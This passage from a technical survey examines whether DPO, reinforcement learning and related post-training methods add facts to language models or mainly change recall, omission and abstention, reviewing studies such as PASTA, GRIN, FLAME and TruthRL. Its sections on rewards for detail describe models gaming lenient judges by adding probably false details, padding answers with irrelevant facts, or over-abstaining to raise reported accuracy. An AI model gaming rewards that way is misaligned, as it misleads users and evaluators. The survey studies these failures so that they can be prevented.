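Llama-2 is unlikely to have stored the false facts beforehand, because they contradict its pretraining data. It is less clear whether the edited model could state them unaided. The published sample outputs include fragments such as "ida Delon" where the target was "Alma Delon", and "BC" where it was "NBC". Such fragments would appear if the test supplied the earlier tokens of the target answer and had the model predict only the next one. If so, the scores overstate how well the model can produce the facts on its own.

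### News from after the cutoff

Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *PASTA*, tried to teach Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the full contents of 128 Japanese entertainment articles. The articles date from May to July 2024, after the model's training cutoff of December 2023. Another language model wrote 200 paraphrases of each article and 50 questions with answers. They then trained Llama in three stages: continued pretraining on the paraphrases, SFT on the questions and answers, and DPO on the same questions. In DPO, the chosen answer was the correct one and the rejected answer was Llama's own.

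The model answered 2% of the questions correctly before training, 14% after continued pretraining, 38% after SFT and 67% after DPO. The last three scores are for questions in the training data. On new questions about the same articles, it scored 54%. Repeating all three stages with new questions raised this to as much as 68%, and using ten times as many questions per article raised it to 82%. The next table shows the results of leaving out one stage.

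| Stages | New questions, first round | Best of six rounds |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 54% | 68% |
| Without DPO | 25% | 46% |
| Without SFT | 30% | 30% |
| Without continued pretraining | 9% | 32% |

DPO used the same correct answers as SFT, so it gave the model another pass over the facts. Repetition alone does not seem to explain the gain, since six rounds without DPO never got past 46%. But the figures are noisy. Each comes from only 100 questions, and two runs that had gone through the same stages scored 38% and 25% after the first SFT.

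Part of the gain may come from dropping false statements. One question asked for the three songs by the singer Fujii Kaze that led a music chart. After SFT, the model named all three in the right order but added a made-up claim that one of them had been number one in Thailand for six weeks, and the judge marked the answer wrong. After DPO, the model named the three songs without that claim, and the judge marked the answer right. The model could already name the songs before DPO, so DPO improved the answer without teaching it that fact.

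PASTA as a whole clearly taught the model new facts that it could state in free answers, but the table suggests that DPO contributed little unless continued pretraining came first. The new questions are a reasonable test of whether the model can handle rewording, although some probably resemble the training questions, and there was no separate test of inference. The specialized model also got somewhat worse at general conversation. Its score on a Japanese benchmark fell from 4.42 to 4.11 after the first round and to 3.81 after the seventh.

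### When the rejected answer is already right

In PASTA, the model started out with almost none of the facts, so most of its rejected answers were wrong. Yamamoto and Kawahara designed style-debiased DPO for models that have already stored many of the facts and whose rejected answers are therefore often right.

A judge model first decides whether each rejected answer is factually right. If it is wrong, the pair has the usual DPO loss. If it is right, the two answers differ mainly in style, so the method reverses the preference and gives the pair a different weight:

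**loss if the rejected answer is wrong = −log σ(β · margin)**

**loss if it is right = −w · log σ(−β · margin)**, with **w = p / (1 − p)**

Here *p* is the share of pairs in which the rejected answer is wrong. If 100 of 300 rejected answers are wrong, *p* is 1/3 and *w* is 1/2. The 100 ordinary pairs, each with a weight of 1, push the model toward the answer key's style, and the 200 reversed pairs, each with a weight of 1/2, push it away equally, so the two effects cancel. The push toward correct facts remains because it comes almost entirely from the ordinary pairs.

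The cancellation is exact only at the start of training, and only if the two answers differ in style the same way in every pair. At first, the reversed pairs also taught the model not to end its answers, so it repeated itself up to the length limit. Excluding the end-of-answer token from the loss mostly fixed this.

The first test used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, which the model had to answer from memory. Continued pretraining on 449 million tokens of synthetic text about 265 articles and stories raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 41.24% to 56.21%. Style-debiased DPO then raised it to a peak of 59.17% halfway through the preference data. Across three random seeds, peak accuracy averaged 58.55%, with a standard deviation of 1.75 points. At twice the learning rate, accuracy peaked at only 56.61%.

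Plain DPO gave no reliable gain at any setting the researchers tried, and its best result was 56.79%. This fits the small effect of DPO that Yang and colleagues found on trivia questions. Discarding the pairs whose rejected answer was correct did not help either. Plain DPO on the remaining pairs reached 56.13% at the learning rate that worked best for the new method.

The second benchmark, AToKE, consists of facts that change over time. For example, it lists the footballer Brian Kidd at Manchester United from 1967 to 1974 and at Arsenal from 1974 to 1976, and the model has to name the club that fits the question. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got 8.6% of these questions right before any further training. The table shows accuracy after continued pretraining and then after each kind of DPO.

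| Model | Rejected answers that were right | Continued pretraining | Then plain DPO | Then style-debiased DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 88.5% | 73.8% | 98.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87% | 84.4% | 48.5% | 89.0% |
| Gemma4-E2B | 27% | 68.4% | 67.3% | 91.6% |

Plain DPO did the most harm to Llama and Qwen, whose rejected answers were mostly right, which fits Yamamoto and Kawahara's explanation. But it did not help Gemma either, although nearly three quarters of Gemma's rejected answers were wrong. Lowering the probability of correct answers therefore cannot be the only problem with plain DPO. Length may be another, because Gemma's rejected answers averaged 14 words and the chosen ones 3, so the model could reduce the loss by learning to write shorter answers. On QuALITY, a version of DPO that corrects only for length reached 57.32%, slightly better than plain DPO.

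### Better access or more storage

The preference data in these two experiments contained hardly any facts that the model had not already trained on. For AToKE, the same kind of questions and answers had made up 55% of the tokens in continued pretraining. For QuALITY, the researchers built the questions from the synthetic texts they had used for continued pretraining, and about two thirds of the model's own answers to these questions were already right. Style-debiased DPO therefore mainly tested whether the model could better access facts it had already trained on, and a gain at this stage cannot show that preferences taught it a fact it had never encountered.

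Yamamoto and Kawahara argue that the gain came entirely from better retrieval, since plain DPO used the same chosen answers and did not improve accuracy. This is not conclusive, because plain DPO also lowered the probability of correct answers, which could have hidden anything the model learned from the chosen ones.

A model can also see a fact without storing it, and may then learn it through further repetition. This could explain part of the improvement in Gemma, which gained the most and had the lowest accuracy after continued pretraining. Each AToKE case supplied about 44 preference pairs, so the model saw the right answers many more times. The study does not include a run that continued SFT on the chosen answers for equally long, which would have shown how much this repetition mattered. For QuALITY, the researchers provide only an estimate, based on a published curve relating accuracy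 to training tokens, that continued pretraining would have needed about 409 million more tokens to reach 59.17%. The preference stage used 10.9 million.

On QuALITY, the model's longer answers also suggest better access to knowledge it already had. After continued pretraining, it wrote 28 words on average, and often just a letter, despite a prompt to reason first. After style-debiased DPO, it wrote about 200 words and usually recalled the story before choosing. When asked why a character named Baxter could not use his own bathroom, the earlier model answered that it was out of order. The new one described the spaceship, explained that the crew had locked the bathroom to keep Baxter from leaving, and chose the right option, that he was trying to sneak off the ship. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues had found that writing down related facts can improve recall without any change to the weights,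 so this effect could account for much of the gain.

The reversed preferences also made some answers worse. By the end of training on QuALITY, 14% of the answers repeated a sentence up to the length limit. On AToKE, one answer repeated the dates of a footballer's time in Hungary's national team 113 times. On questions about a new fact with an explicit date, Qwen gained 725 correct answers but lost 1,001. In 72% of the lost cases, it gave the answer to a different case in the dataset, which looks more like interference between facts than a change of style.

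AToKE uses free-form answers, and only 3.48% of its test questions match a training question word for word. But the test questions follow the same templates as the training data, and the model has to do little more than match a fact to a time period. QuALITY has harder questions about motives and causes, but they are all multiple choice.

### Adding the right answer to the samples

On-policy reinforcement learning cannot teach a fact that the model never guesses, so *From Memorization to Absorption* (Hou, An and colleagues, 2026) adds the right answer to the model's sampled answers. The method, GRIN, starts with SFT on questions and answers that the model extracts from each sentence of a document. The model then writes more varied questions and answers with the whole document in its prompt. In the last stage, it answers each of these questions eight times without the document, and GRIN adds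 the answer written with the document as a ninth.

The algorithm calculates the advantage of each answer as its reward minus the group's average. With a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, the added answer has the following advantage when *k* of the eight samples are right:

**A = 1 − (k + 1)/9 = (8 − k)/9**

When every sample fails, the added answer has an advantage of 8/9 and dominates the update. Its advantage falls to 4/9 when half the samples are right and to 0 when all are right. The update for the added answer is the ordinary SFT update multiplied by this advantage. In effect, the model gets SFT on the questions it cannot yet answer, and the SFT weakens as the model learns the answers.

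Hou and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B on 776 encyclopedia articles and passages that it could not answer questions about. In an example from their paper, a marine biologist born in 1962 became director of an institute in 2008. A recall question asks for his nationality, a multi-source question asks for both his nationality and his profession, and an inference question asks how old he was when he became director.

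| Training | Recall | Multi-source | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.43% | 1.02% | 0.55% |
| SFT on the same questions and answers | 27.57% | 5.46% | 9.29% |
| Autonomous Learning (SFT, then DPO) | 43.40% | 2.05% | 6.56% |
| Self-Tuning (SFT) | 54.54% | 11.43% | 7.10% |
| GRIN with ordinary GRPO | 5.28% | 0.00% | 0.21% |
| GRIN | 52.49% | 21.16% | 31.69% |
| None, but with the document in the prompt | 76.54% | 34.81% | 36.61% |

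GRIN taught the model no more individual facts than the best SFT method did, but the model could use those facts far better. On questions that required inference, it came close to the untrained model given the document in its prompt, which may be near the limit of what such a small model can work out. The comparison with SFT on the same questions and answers shows that the training text alone does not explain the result. Whether a model can use what it has memorized seems to depend heavily on how training weights the text and whether the model also trains on its own answers.

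Some of the older passages may have been in Qwen's pretraining data, so failing to answer does not prove that it had not stored the facts. The researchers avoided this problem in a second test by rewriting 252 articles with false facts that contradicted Qwen's existing answers, such as Apple trading on the New York Stock Exchange under the symbol APL. GRIN scored 54.64% on recall, 34.37% on multi-source questions and 42.38% on inference. The share of recall questions for which the old fact appeared in at least one of five sampled answers fell from 90% before training to 24% after. With Llama-3.2-3B, GRIN's lead over Self-Tuning was much smaller, at 37.95% against 33.80% on inference.

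GRIN does well on all four tests, but its facts come from text, first in SFT and then in the added answers. *Typhoon-S* (2026), which describes a method for building models for particular countries and fields, also supplies text by adding next-token training on relevant documents at random points during GRPO. It does this because earlier work suggested that reinforcement learning mostly amplifies knowledge the model already has.

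GRIN's run with ordinary GRPO comes closest to testing whether scores alone can teach unfamiliar facts. It started with the same SFT but left out the added answers, and the model ended with lower recall than the untrained model. Hou and colleagues attribute this to a lack of learning signal, since the model almost never found the right answer. But with no signal at all, GRPO would have left the model as it was after SFT. The reward also gave up to one point for the right format and for words shared with the correct answer, so training could favor some wrong answers over others.

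The KL penalty was also unusually strong, with β = 5 instead of the usual 0.01 to 0.1. A right answer could earn at most 2 points. If the ordinary GRPO run used the same penalty, optimal training would raise the probability of a 2-point answer, relative to an answer with no reward, by a factor of only exp(2/5), or about 1.5. Even a model that often guessed the right answer could not have learned much from these rewards, so the run provides little evidence about what a model could learn with a weaker penalty.

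## Training models to prefer accurate answers

Much preference training for accuracy tries to make a model state fewer falsehoods with the facts it already has, rather than teach it new ones. Suppose a model usually answers that Anya Briar Forger's birthday is March 3, when the right date is October 2. Training could remove the error in four ways. If the weights already encode October 2, the model could learn to choose it over March 3 (better recall). It could also learn to write about Anya without mentioning a date (omission) or to answer that it doesn't know (abstention). Finally, it could learn October 2 from a training pair whose chosen answer states the date (correction), which is the only one of the four that puts a new fact into the weights.

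All four reduce the number of false statements, so a lower count alone can't show which one happened. For long answers, researchers usually report precision, the share of an answer's claims that are true. Here are two possible results of training a model whose biographies average 20 true claims and 20 false ones.

| | True claims | False claims | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20 | 20 | 50% |
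| After omission | 12 | 3 | 80% |
| After better recall | 32 | 8 | 80% |

Precision is 80% in both cases, but omission removes eight true claims and better recall adds twelve, so counting true claims helps to distinguish the two. To rule out correction as well, researchers have to test the model on people who don't appear in the training pairs.

### Pairs built from a model's own answers

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, built preference pairs without human labels because professional fact-checkers need about nine minutes to check one generated biography. Llama-1 7B wrote ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people. GPT-3.5 split these into individual claims, and a smaller model checked each claim against Wikipedia. Whenever two biographies of the same person had different shares of supported claims, the one with the higher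 share became the chosen answer. The researchers used these pairs, up to 45 per person, for DPO.

A second version needed no outside source. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, such as which instrument Yo-Yo Ma plays, and the model answered it 20 times. The claim's score was the share of answers that agreed with the most common one. The table gives average counts for 59 people who were not in the training data.

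| Training | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-1, SFT only | 13.8 | 12.2 |
| Llama-1, pairs scored with Wikipedia | 14.8 | 3.8 |
| Llama-1, pairs scored by confidence | 10.6 | 2.9 |
| Llama-2, SFT only | 12.2 | 5.2 |
| Llama-2, pairs scored with Wikipedia | 17.1 | 2.0 |
| Llama-2, pairs scored by confidence | 11.3 | 2.1 |

The confidence-based pairs mainly taught omission, since both models produced fewer true claims as well as fewer false ones. With the Wikipedia-based pairs, Llama-1 produced about eight fewer false claims but only one more true claim, so most of its improvement was omission too. Llama-2's result is better evidence of recall, because it produced about five more true claims per biography. Correction is unlikely to explain this gain, because the pairs contained no biographies of the test people. Some of the new claims may just be safer, though, since a checker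 counts "he was a musician" the same as an obscure date.

Human raters found that 84.6% of the claims in Llama-1's biographies were true after training on the Wikipedia-based pairs, compared with 58.2% after SFT alone, so the gain in precision does not seem to come from exploiting the automatic checker. The biographies also had simpler sentences and a less conversational tone after this training.

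Comparing whole biographies is a rather imprecise way to teach accuracy. If the chosen biography has eight true claims and two false ones, and the rejected one has five of each, DPO trains the model toward two false claims and away from five true ones. *Mask-DPO* (2025) avoids this by training only on the correct sentences of the chosen answer and the incorrect sentences of the rejected one.

### Chosen answers that are richer than the model's knowledge

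Tian and colleagues had a language model write both the chosen and the rejected answers from memory. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when the chosen answers contain facts that the model may lack. In a pilot experiment, Llama-2 7B wrote biographies of 500 people with relevant documents in its prompt. The researchers used these as the chosen answers in DPO, and biographies that the model wrote without documents as the rejected ones. In a second run, the model wrote both answers without documents, and the researchers used an automatic fact-checker to choose between them. The table shows the results for a separate set of 183 people.

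| Llama-2 7B | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Base model with documents in its prompt | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| SFT on biographies written without documents | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| SFT on biographies written with documents | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO, both answers written without documents | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO, chosen answers written with documents | 12.7 | 34.9 |

Training the model to prefer the more accurate biographies increased its false claims by more than half and slightly reduced its true ones. Lin et al. think the documents introduced information the model did not have, which encouraged it to state things it could not support. Gekhman et al. and Kang et al. had found a similar effect with SFT.

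It is less clear why DPO did so much more damage than SFT on the same kind of text. The pairs did not generally favor biographies with more claims. On the test people, the base model averaged about 35 claims with documents and 36 without, but after DPO it averaged 48. The model may have learned to prefer the specific detail found in documents and then produced more of it than its examples contained, as Geng and colleagues' model did with headings. The pilot also didn't test whether the model had learned the facts in the pairs. It could have learned many facts about the 500 people in training while inventing more about everyone else.

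Human-written answers had a similar effect in the main experiment, which used Llama-2 70B. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 3,200 instructions with answers written by people. In a second version, they replaced the human answers to factual questions with answers the base model had written.

| Llama-2 70B | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| Base model with five examples in its prompt | 15.3 | 13.5 |
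| SFT on human answers | 21.1 | 26.8 |
| SFT with the model's own answers to factual questions | 19.9 | 19.5 |
| SFT on human answers, then DPO for helpfulness | 24.6 | 35.0 |
| FLAME | 25.9 | 28.5 |

Training the model on human answers made it write more and state more claims, both true and false. Training it on its own answers to factual questions instead left each biography with about one fewer true claim and seven fewer false ones.

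FLAME starts from the model fine-tuned partly on its own answers and trains it on two kinds of DPO pairs. One kind favors more helpful answers. The other, used only for factual questions, favors whichever of the model's own answers has the largest share of supported claims. Compared with a model trained the ordinary way, on human answers and helpfulness pairs, the FLAME model made 6.5 fewer false claims per biography and 1.3 more true ones. These counts suggest that it left out claims it would have gotten wrong and perhaps recalled slightly more facts. The paper's examples also suggest omission. Asked about the little-known actress Marianne McAndrew, the ordinary model wrote a detailed biography with many errors, while the FLAME model kept its answer short. Both models wrote detailed, mostly correct biographies of the better-known Ji Sung.

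For *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained these 70-billion-parameter models. FLAME's biographies were again more precise than the ordinary pipeline's, at 54.2% against 51.6%. But on general instructions, a judge model preferred FLAME's answers only 37.7% of the time, compared with 51.2% in the original study. This may be partly because the original reward models were never released, so the researchers had to use others.

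### How a reward for detail adds errors

People and reward models tend to prefer detailed, confident answers, and they often can't tell whether the details are true. Suppose a judge gives one point for each extra detail and takes off three points for a false one, but notices only a tenth of the false ones. If a detail has a 30% chance of being true, adding it changes the expected score by

**1 − 0.7 × 0.1 × 3 = +0.79**

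The model therefore gains by adding a detail that is probably false. If the judge caught every error, the model would lose 1.1 points by adding the same detail.

FLAME's experiments show this effect. After DPO for helpfulness alone, the model fine-tuned on human answers wrote biographies that were 22% longer, with 3.5 more true claims and 8.2 more false ones on average. Only 30% of the net added claims were true, compared with 44% of the claims before DPO. This pattern would appear if the model stated its most certain facts first and filled longer answers with less certain ones. Llama-2-Chat, which Meta had trained with its own preference data, was less accurate still, with an average of 23.4 true claims and 43.6 false ones per biography.

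One remedy is to charge for every claim. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) uses the reward

**reward = Σ (z_k − ε)**

where *z_k* is 1 if claim *k* is correct and 0 if it isn't, and ε is a fixed cost. A claim that is true with probability *p* adds *p* − ε on average, so it is worth including only if *p* is greater than ε. With no cost, even a wild guess can only help. With a cost of 0.5, the model does best to include only claims that are more likely true than false.

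### Guarding against short and irrelevant answers

A reward for precision alone has the opposite weakness, because a single safe claim can score 100%. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, designed a reward to prevent this:

**reward = F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ R**

*T* is the number of claims in an answer, and *F* is the number that a web search supports. *R* is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to the base model's and 0 otherwise. An answer that doesn't follow the required format gets a reward of −1. The 1 in the denominator keeps the first term low for very short answers. The term is 0 for an answer with no claims, 0.5 for an answer with one claim that is supported, and 0.91 for an answer with ten claims that are all supported. The second term rewards detail more directly.

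The judge is included because a model can also pad its answers with true but irrelevant facts. In an early run, the model answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by calling him an immigration attorney and then listing facts about immigration law.

Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason before answering, first with SFT and then with a version of GRPO. The table gives averages over six benchmarks. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred a model's answers to the original model's.

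| Reward terms | True claims | False claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and judge | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |

The version without the judge or the detail term stated more true claims than the original model, but some were irrelevant. The researchers chose precision plus the judge for their main model, which raised precision from 45.0% to 68.1%. A DPO version reached almost the same precision, 67.8%, but its answers won only 37.8% of comparisons.

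The main model made 5.5 more true claims per answer and 11.3 fewer false ones, which suggests that it both recalled more of what it already knew and left out more false claims. Training scored the model's own answers but didn't give it texts containing facts it lacked, so there is little reason to think the new true claims came from corrections to its knowledge.

Amatya and colleagues could not reproduce this improvement, but they used about a tenth of the training steps and trained small added matrices instead of all the weights. In their experiments, precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 points on other factual prompts, while the number of true claims fell. They found that 36% of the model's biographies contained true but irrelevant claims. This reward may not be the cause, since the rate was around 40% for all the methods that gave long answers.

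They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five factuality methods, including FLAME and the method of Chen and colleagues, and compared them on the same four benchmarks. None substantially improved on the untrained model. FAITH, a method trained on short answers, had the highest precision on biographies, but it cut the average biography from 274 words to 3 and the average number of supported claims from 12 to 0.4. The researchers ran each method only once and with less training than the original studies, so the comparison doesn't show that the methods can't work. The measurements were also fragile, since checking claims against Wikipedia articles instead of web search results lowered precision by about 20 points, a larger change than any of the methods produced.

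### Rewarding facts the base model can already state

In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to increase the number of true claims more directly. They sampled eight answers to each training question from the base model, checked the claims against Wikipedia, and collected the supported ones in a checklist. During reinforcement learning, the model gained reward for including facts from the checklist and lost reward for contradicting them. A separate reward model estimated whether each claim in the answer was true.

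The ablation for Qwen2.5-14B shows how each part affected results on LongWiki, a benchmark of questions about Wikipedia topics. Recall here is the number of supported claims in an answer relative to a fixed target of 32.

| Reward | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 66.1% | 43.5% |
| Checklist only | 67.8% | 42.4% |
| Truthfulness only | 36.9% | 72.4% |
| Both | 68.1% | 55.2% |

With the truthfulness reward alone, the model became much more precise but lost almost half its recall, as would happen if it were leaving claims out. With both rewards, it kept its true claims and dropped many false ones. On LongFact, a benchmark that asks for long factual answers, recall also rose from 61.4% to 77.6%, and precision rose from 68.5% to 70.4%.

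These measurements suggest that recall improved, with some omission. The researchers kept the training questions separate from the test questions, and every checklist fact came from an answer the base model had written. Li and colleagues say they wanted the model to express what it had already learned, not to learn new facts.

### Learning to say "I don't know"

Whether a reward teaches abstention depends on the scores for right answers, wrong answers and abstaining. If a model's best answer is right with probability *p*, answering earns more on average than abstaining when

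**p > (r_abstain − r_wrong) / (r_right − r_wrong)**

If abstaining scores the same as a wrong answer, the confidence threshold for answering is zero. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared this two-way reward with a three-way reward that gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. The three-way reward raises the threshold to 50%. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on questions from one benchmark and tested it on four, without giving it documents to consult.

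| Llama-3.1-8B, average of four benchmarks | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| SFT with "I don't know" for questions it always failed | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Two-way reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

The two-way reward produced the most right answers and also the most hallucinations. The model stopped abstaining, which increased right answers by 4.6 points and wrong answers by 10.2. The three-way reward reduced wrong answers by 32.6 points and right answers by 1.1, while abstentions rose by 33.7 points, the sum of the two. The reduction in wrong answers therefore came entirely from abstention, since the model stated no more facts than before.

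SFT on "I don't know" was less selective. It led to about as many abstentions but lowered the model's share of right answers by 12 points. This fits Goldberg's argument that fixed training answers are a poor way to teach a model the limits of its knowledge.

Rewards can also teach a model to abstain too much. *KARL* (2026) describes how this happens with a fixed three-way reward under GRPO. When a group of sampled answers contains only errors and abstentions, abstaining always scores above average, so it becomes more likely. If the model starts to abstain in every sample, all the scores are equal and the model stops learning. By then it may be declining questions it could have learned to answer.

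Amatya and colleagues found an extreme case when they tested a model that Ren and colleagues had trained with a method called KnowRL. The reward was 2 for a right answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering had a higher expected reward than declining only when the model had more than a two-thirds chance of being right. On 500 SimpleQA questions, the model's reported accuracy, which counts only the questions it attempted, rose from 2.0% to 5.7%. But the share of questions it declined rose from 10% to 93%, and its right answers fell from nine to two.

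An unrelated method, also called *KnowRL*, rewards a model for judging its own abilities consistently. Kale and Dhami (2025) had a model invent tasks that it considered feasible or infeasible and then judge each one eight times. The reward was the share of judgments that agreed with the majority, which was not checked against any outside source. After 30 rounds, Llama-3.1-8B's F1 score for telling answerable from unanswerable questions rose from 56.1% to 63.1%, and Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 62.2% to 68.3%.

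This supports the first step toward abstention, recognizing what one can't answer. It doesn't show that the models then gave fewer false answers, because Kale and Dhami didn't measure factual accuracy. The test also measures whether models can tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones, not whether they can tell the facts they have stored from those they lack. A model could earn the full reward by being consistently wrong about its abilities. During training, the models did learn to raise agreement by using trivially easy or needlessly complicated tasks, which the researchers had to filter out.

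### Corrections from the training pairs

Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) argue in *PretrainRL* that a model often gives a popular wrong answer because its pretraining text mentions that answer far more often than the right one. Their method aims to correct these errors by lowering the probability of the popular wrong answers so that the right ones can become more likely. Despite the name, training starts from base models that have already been pretrained and is a form of continued pretraining.

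The researchers found the 20 answers a model gave most often to each type of question. They then made five pairs for every question, each with the right answer as the chosen response and a different one of these common answers as the rejected response. The loss combined DPO with ordinary next-token training on the right answer, which works like the SFT term others have added to DPO.

The table shows accuracy for the base version of Qwen3-4B on PopQA and on a second set of questions built from Wikidata.

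| Training | PopQA | Wikidata questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1% | 20.7% |
| DPO only | 9.7% | 33.8% |
| Next-token loss only | 30.0% | 37.4% |
| Both | 37.7% | 46.2% |

On PopQA, DPO alone made the model less accurate even though every chosen answer was correct. Likelihood displacement could explain this, and the researchers warn of a similar effect when the right answer is initially very unlikely. Most of the gain from combining DPO with next-token training comes from the next-token loss. But the combination did better than either loss alone, so making common errors less likely seems to help a model learn the correction. The size of this benefit is uncertain. With Llama-3-8B, next-token training alone lowered accuracy on PopQA from 23.7% to 13.4%, while the combination raised it to 50.2%.

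Liu and colleagues trained on the PopQA questions and appear to have tested on the same ones, so their results are evidence that models can learn corrections from pairs but show little about recall of other facts. It is also unclear how many of the corrections were new to the models. One example is Yungay, the capital of Yungay Province in Peru. Asked what Yungay is the capital of, the model ranked "Yungay Province" 29th among 50 candidate answers, with a probability of about 10⁻³². The researchers take its presence on the list as a sign of latent memory, but a model could produce that answer just by repeating the name in the question. Either way, reinforcement learning on the model's own samples would practically never have found this answer.

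The researchers chose base models because they expected post-training to make a model's knowledge more rigid, but in their comparison the base model gained only slightly more. The same method raised the post-trained version of Qwen3-4B from 10.7% to 33.2% on PopQA, a gain of 22.5 points, compared with 24.6 for the base model. Preference pairs can therefore correct a post-trained model's answers too, at least when the loss also includes next-token training on the right answers.

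The base model mostly kept its other abilities. Its MMLU score barely changed, from 52.4% to 52.0%, but its score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from 71.8% to 66.1%. Neither benchmark would reveal the harm found in FLAME's pilot, where a model trained toward unfamiliar facts made more false claims about other people. To find out whether corrections cause the same harm, researchers would have to count false claims about people and places that the pairs don't mention.

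## Comparing the inside of models before and after post-training

The experiments so far were mostly designed to change what a model states about the world. Ordinary post-training uses a mixture of chat, mathematics, coding and safety data that includes facts only incidentally. Researchers can study its effect on a model's knowledge by comparing checkpoints, the copies of the weights that developers save after each stage. Few developers release them, but the Allen Institute for AI does so for its Tülu and Olmo models.

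### Scores after each stage

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) post-trained three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on mathematics and instruction following. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) put its own base models through the same three stages to produce Instruct models and Think models, of which only the Think models reason before answering. Both teams tested their checkpoints on PopQA's closed-book questions about people, places and works.

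| PopQA accuracy | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 29.3% | 29.3% | 29.1% |
| Tülu 3 70B | 48.6% | 46.3% | 46.5% |
| Tülu 3 405B | 55.7% | 55.4% | 55.5% |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 20.8% | 24.7% | 23.7% |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 33.1% | 37.0% | 31.9% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | 16.5% | 20.7% | 14.1% |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B | 23.7% | 28.5% | 25.0% |

DPO left Tülu 3's PopQA scores almost unchanged at two sizes and lowered them by about 2 points at the third. But it raised the 8B model's score from 46.8% to 56.1% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model rates true answers above popular misconceptions. The 8B model got better at rating true answers above false ones without stating any more of PopQA's facts.

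All four Olmo models gained 4 to 5 points on PopQA from DPO. Repeating the test typically changed a score by less than 0.2 points, so the gains are more than measurement noise. They are the closest thing in these tables to evidence that preference optimization adds facts. The preference pairs could have supplied some facts, because for many of them the developers had Qwen3 32B write the chosen answer and Qwen3 0.6B, a model about fifty times smaller, write the rejected one.

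But reinforcement learning then lowered all four scores, and Olmo 3 Instruct 7B ended below its score after SFT. When Ettinger and colleagues trained the 32B Think model for about three times as long, its score fell a little further, to 30.9%. If DPO had added facts, the model would have had to lose them, or lose access to them, while training on mathematics, code and chat. That is possible, since new facts can be fragile, but it seems likelier that the rise after DPO and the fall after reinforcement learning both came mainly from changes in how the models answered. For example, preference data tends to favor long answers, and a long answer has more chances to include the right name.

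Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's assistant, and Tülu 3 8B had the same pretraining, but in Lambert and colleagues' tests they scored 20.2% and 29.1% on PopQA. Meta's 70B assistant scored 46.4%, and Nemotron, which another team made by training that assistant further, scored 36.4%. Lambert and colleagues warn that many of the lowest scores in their tables come from models that ignored the format of the example questions or repeated themselves. A gap of ten points may therefore reflect very little difference in knowledge.

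The name of a benchmark can also be misleading. Olmo 3 Instruct 7B scored 79.3% on SimpleQA in the main results, where it could search the web, but only 3.3% without tools.

The tables start after SFT, so they leave out the base model. Testing a base model fairly is hard, because it may not answer in the expected way even when it has stored the fact. Zhang and colleagues tested both the base and Instruct versions of Qwen2.5-32B on their multiple-choice questions about medical codes.

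| Qwen2.5-32B | Asked for the answer only | Told to recall the code's category first |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 22.1% | 40.4% |
| Instruct | 37.9% | 46.9% |

With the plain prompt, post-training seems to have added 16 points. With the more helpful prompt, which contained no medical facts, the difference was 6.5 points, and the base model scored higher than the Instruct model had with the plain prompt. More than half of the apparent gain could therefore be had from the base model by changing the prompt. The other 6.5 points could come from new facts, or from facts already in the base model that a still better prompt would have drawn out.

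Long answers can become more factual while accuracy on short ones falls. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) measured how many claims were supported in long answers from the 7B Olmo 3 Instruct checkpoints. After DPO, the model made more supported claims than after SFT and also refused more often. Reinforcement learning then increased the share of claims that were supported, while PopQA accuracy fell from 20.7% to 14.1%. A model that began making fewer doubtful claims would show both changes, even if it had not gained or lost any facts. In the same study, the base model was also fine-tuned without preference data, on answers matched to what it knew. This version was more precise than any of the Olmo checkpoints and made about as many supported claims.

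### Following one statement through a network

A model's answers depend on much more than the facts it has stored, so some researchers compare the computations inside models before and after post-training. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) used short statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." Each prompt contains four labeled examples, two true and two false, followed by a statement that the model must label TRUE or FALSE. Each of the model's 32 layers computes a hidden state for every token, so even this short sentence produces a few hundred hidden states.

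Causal tracing finds the ones that matter for the answer. The researchers first run the true statement and save its hidden states. Then they run a false statement that differs only in the city, "The city of Seattle is in France," but replace a single hidden state with the one from the true statement. For each replacement they record

**M = log (P(TRUE) / P(FALSE))**

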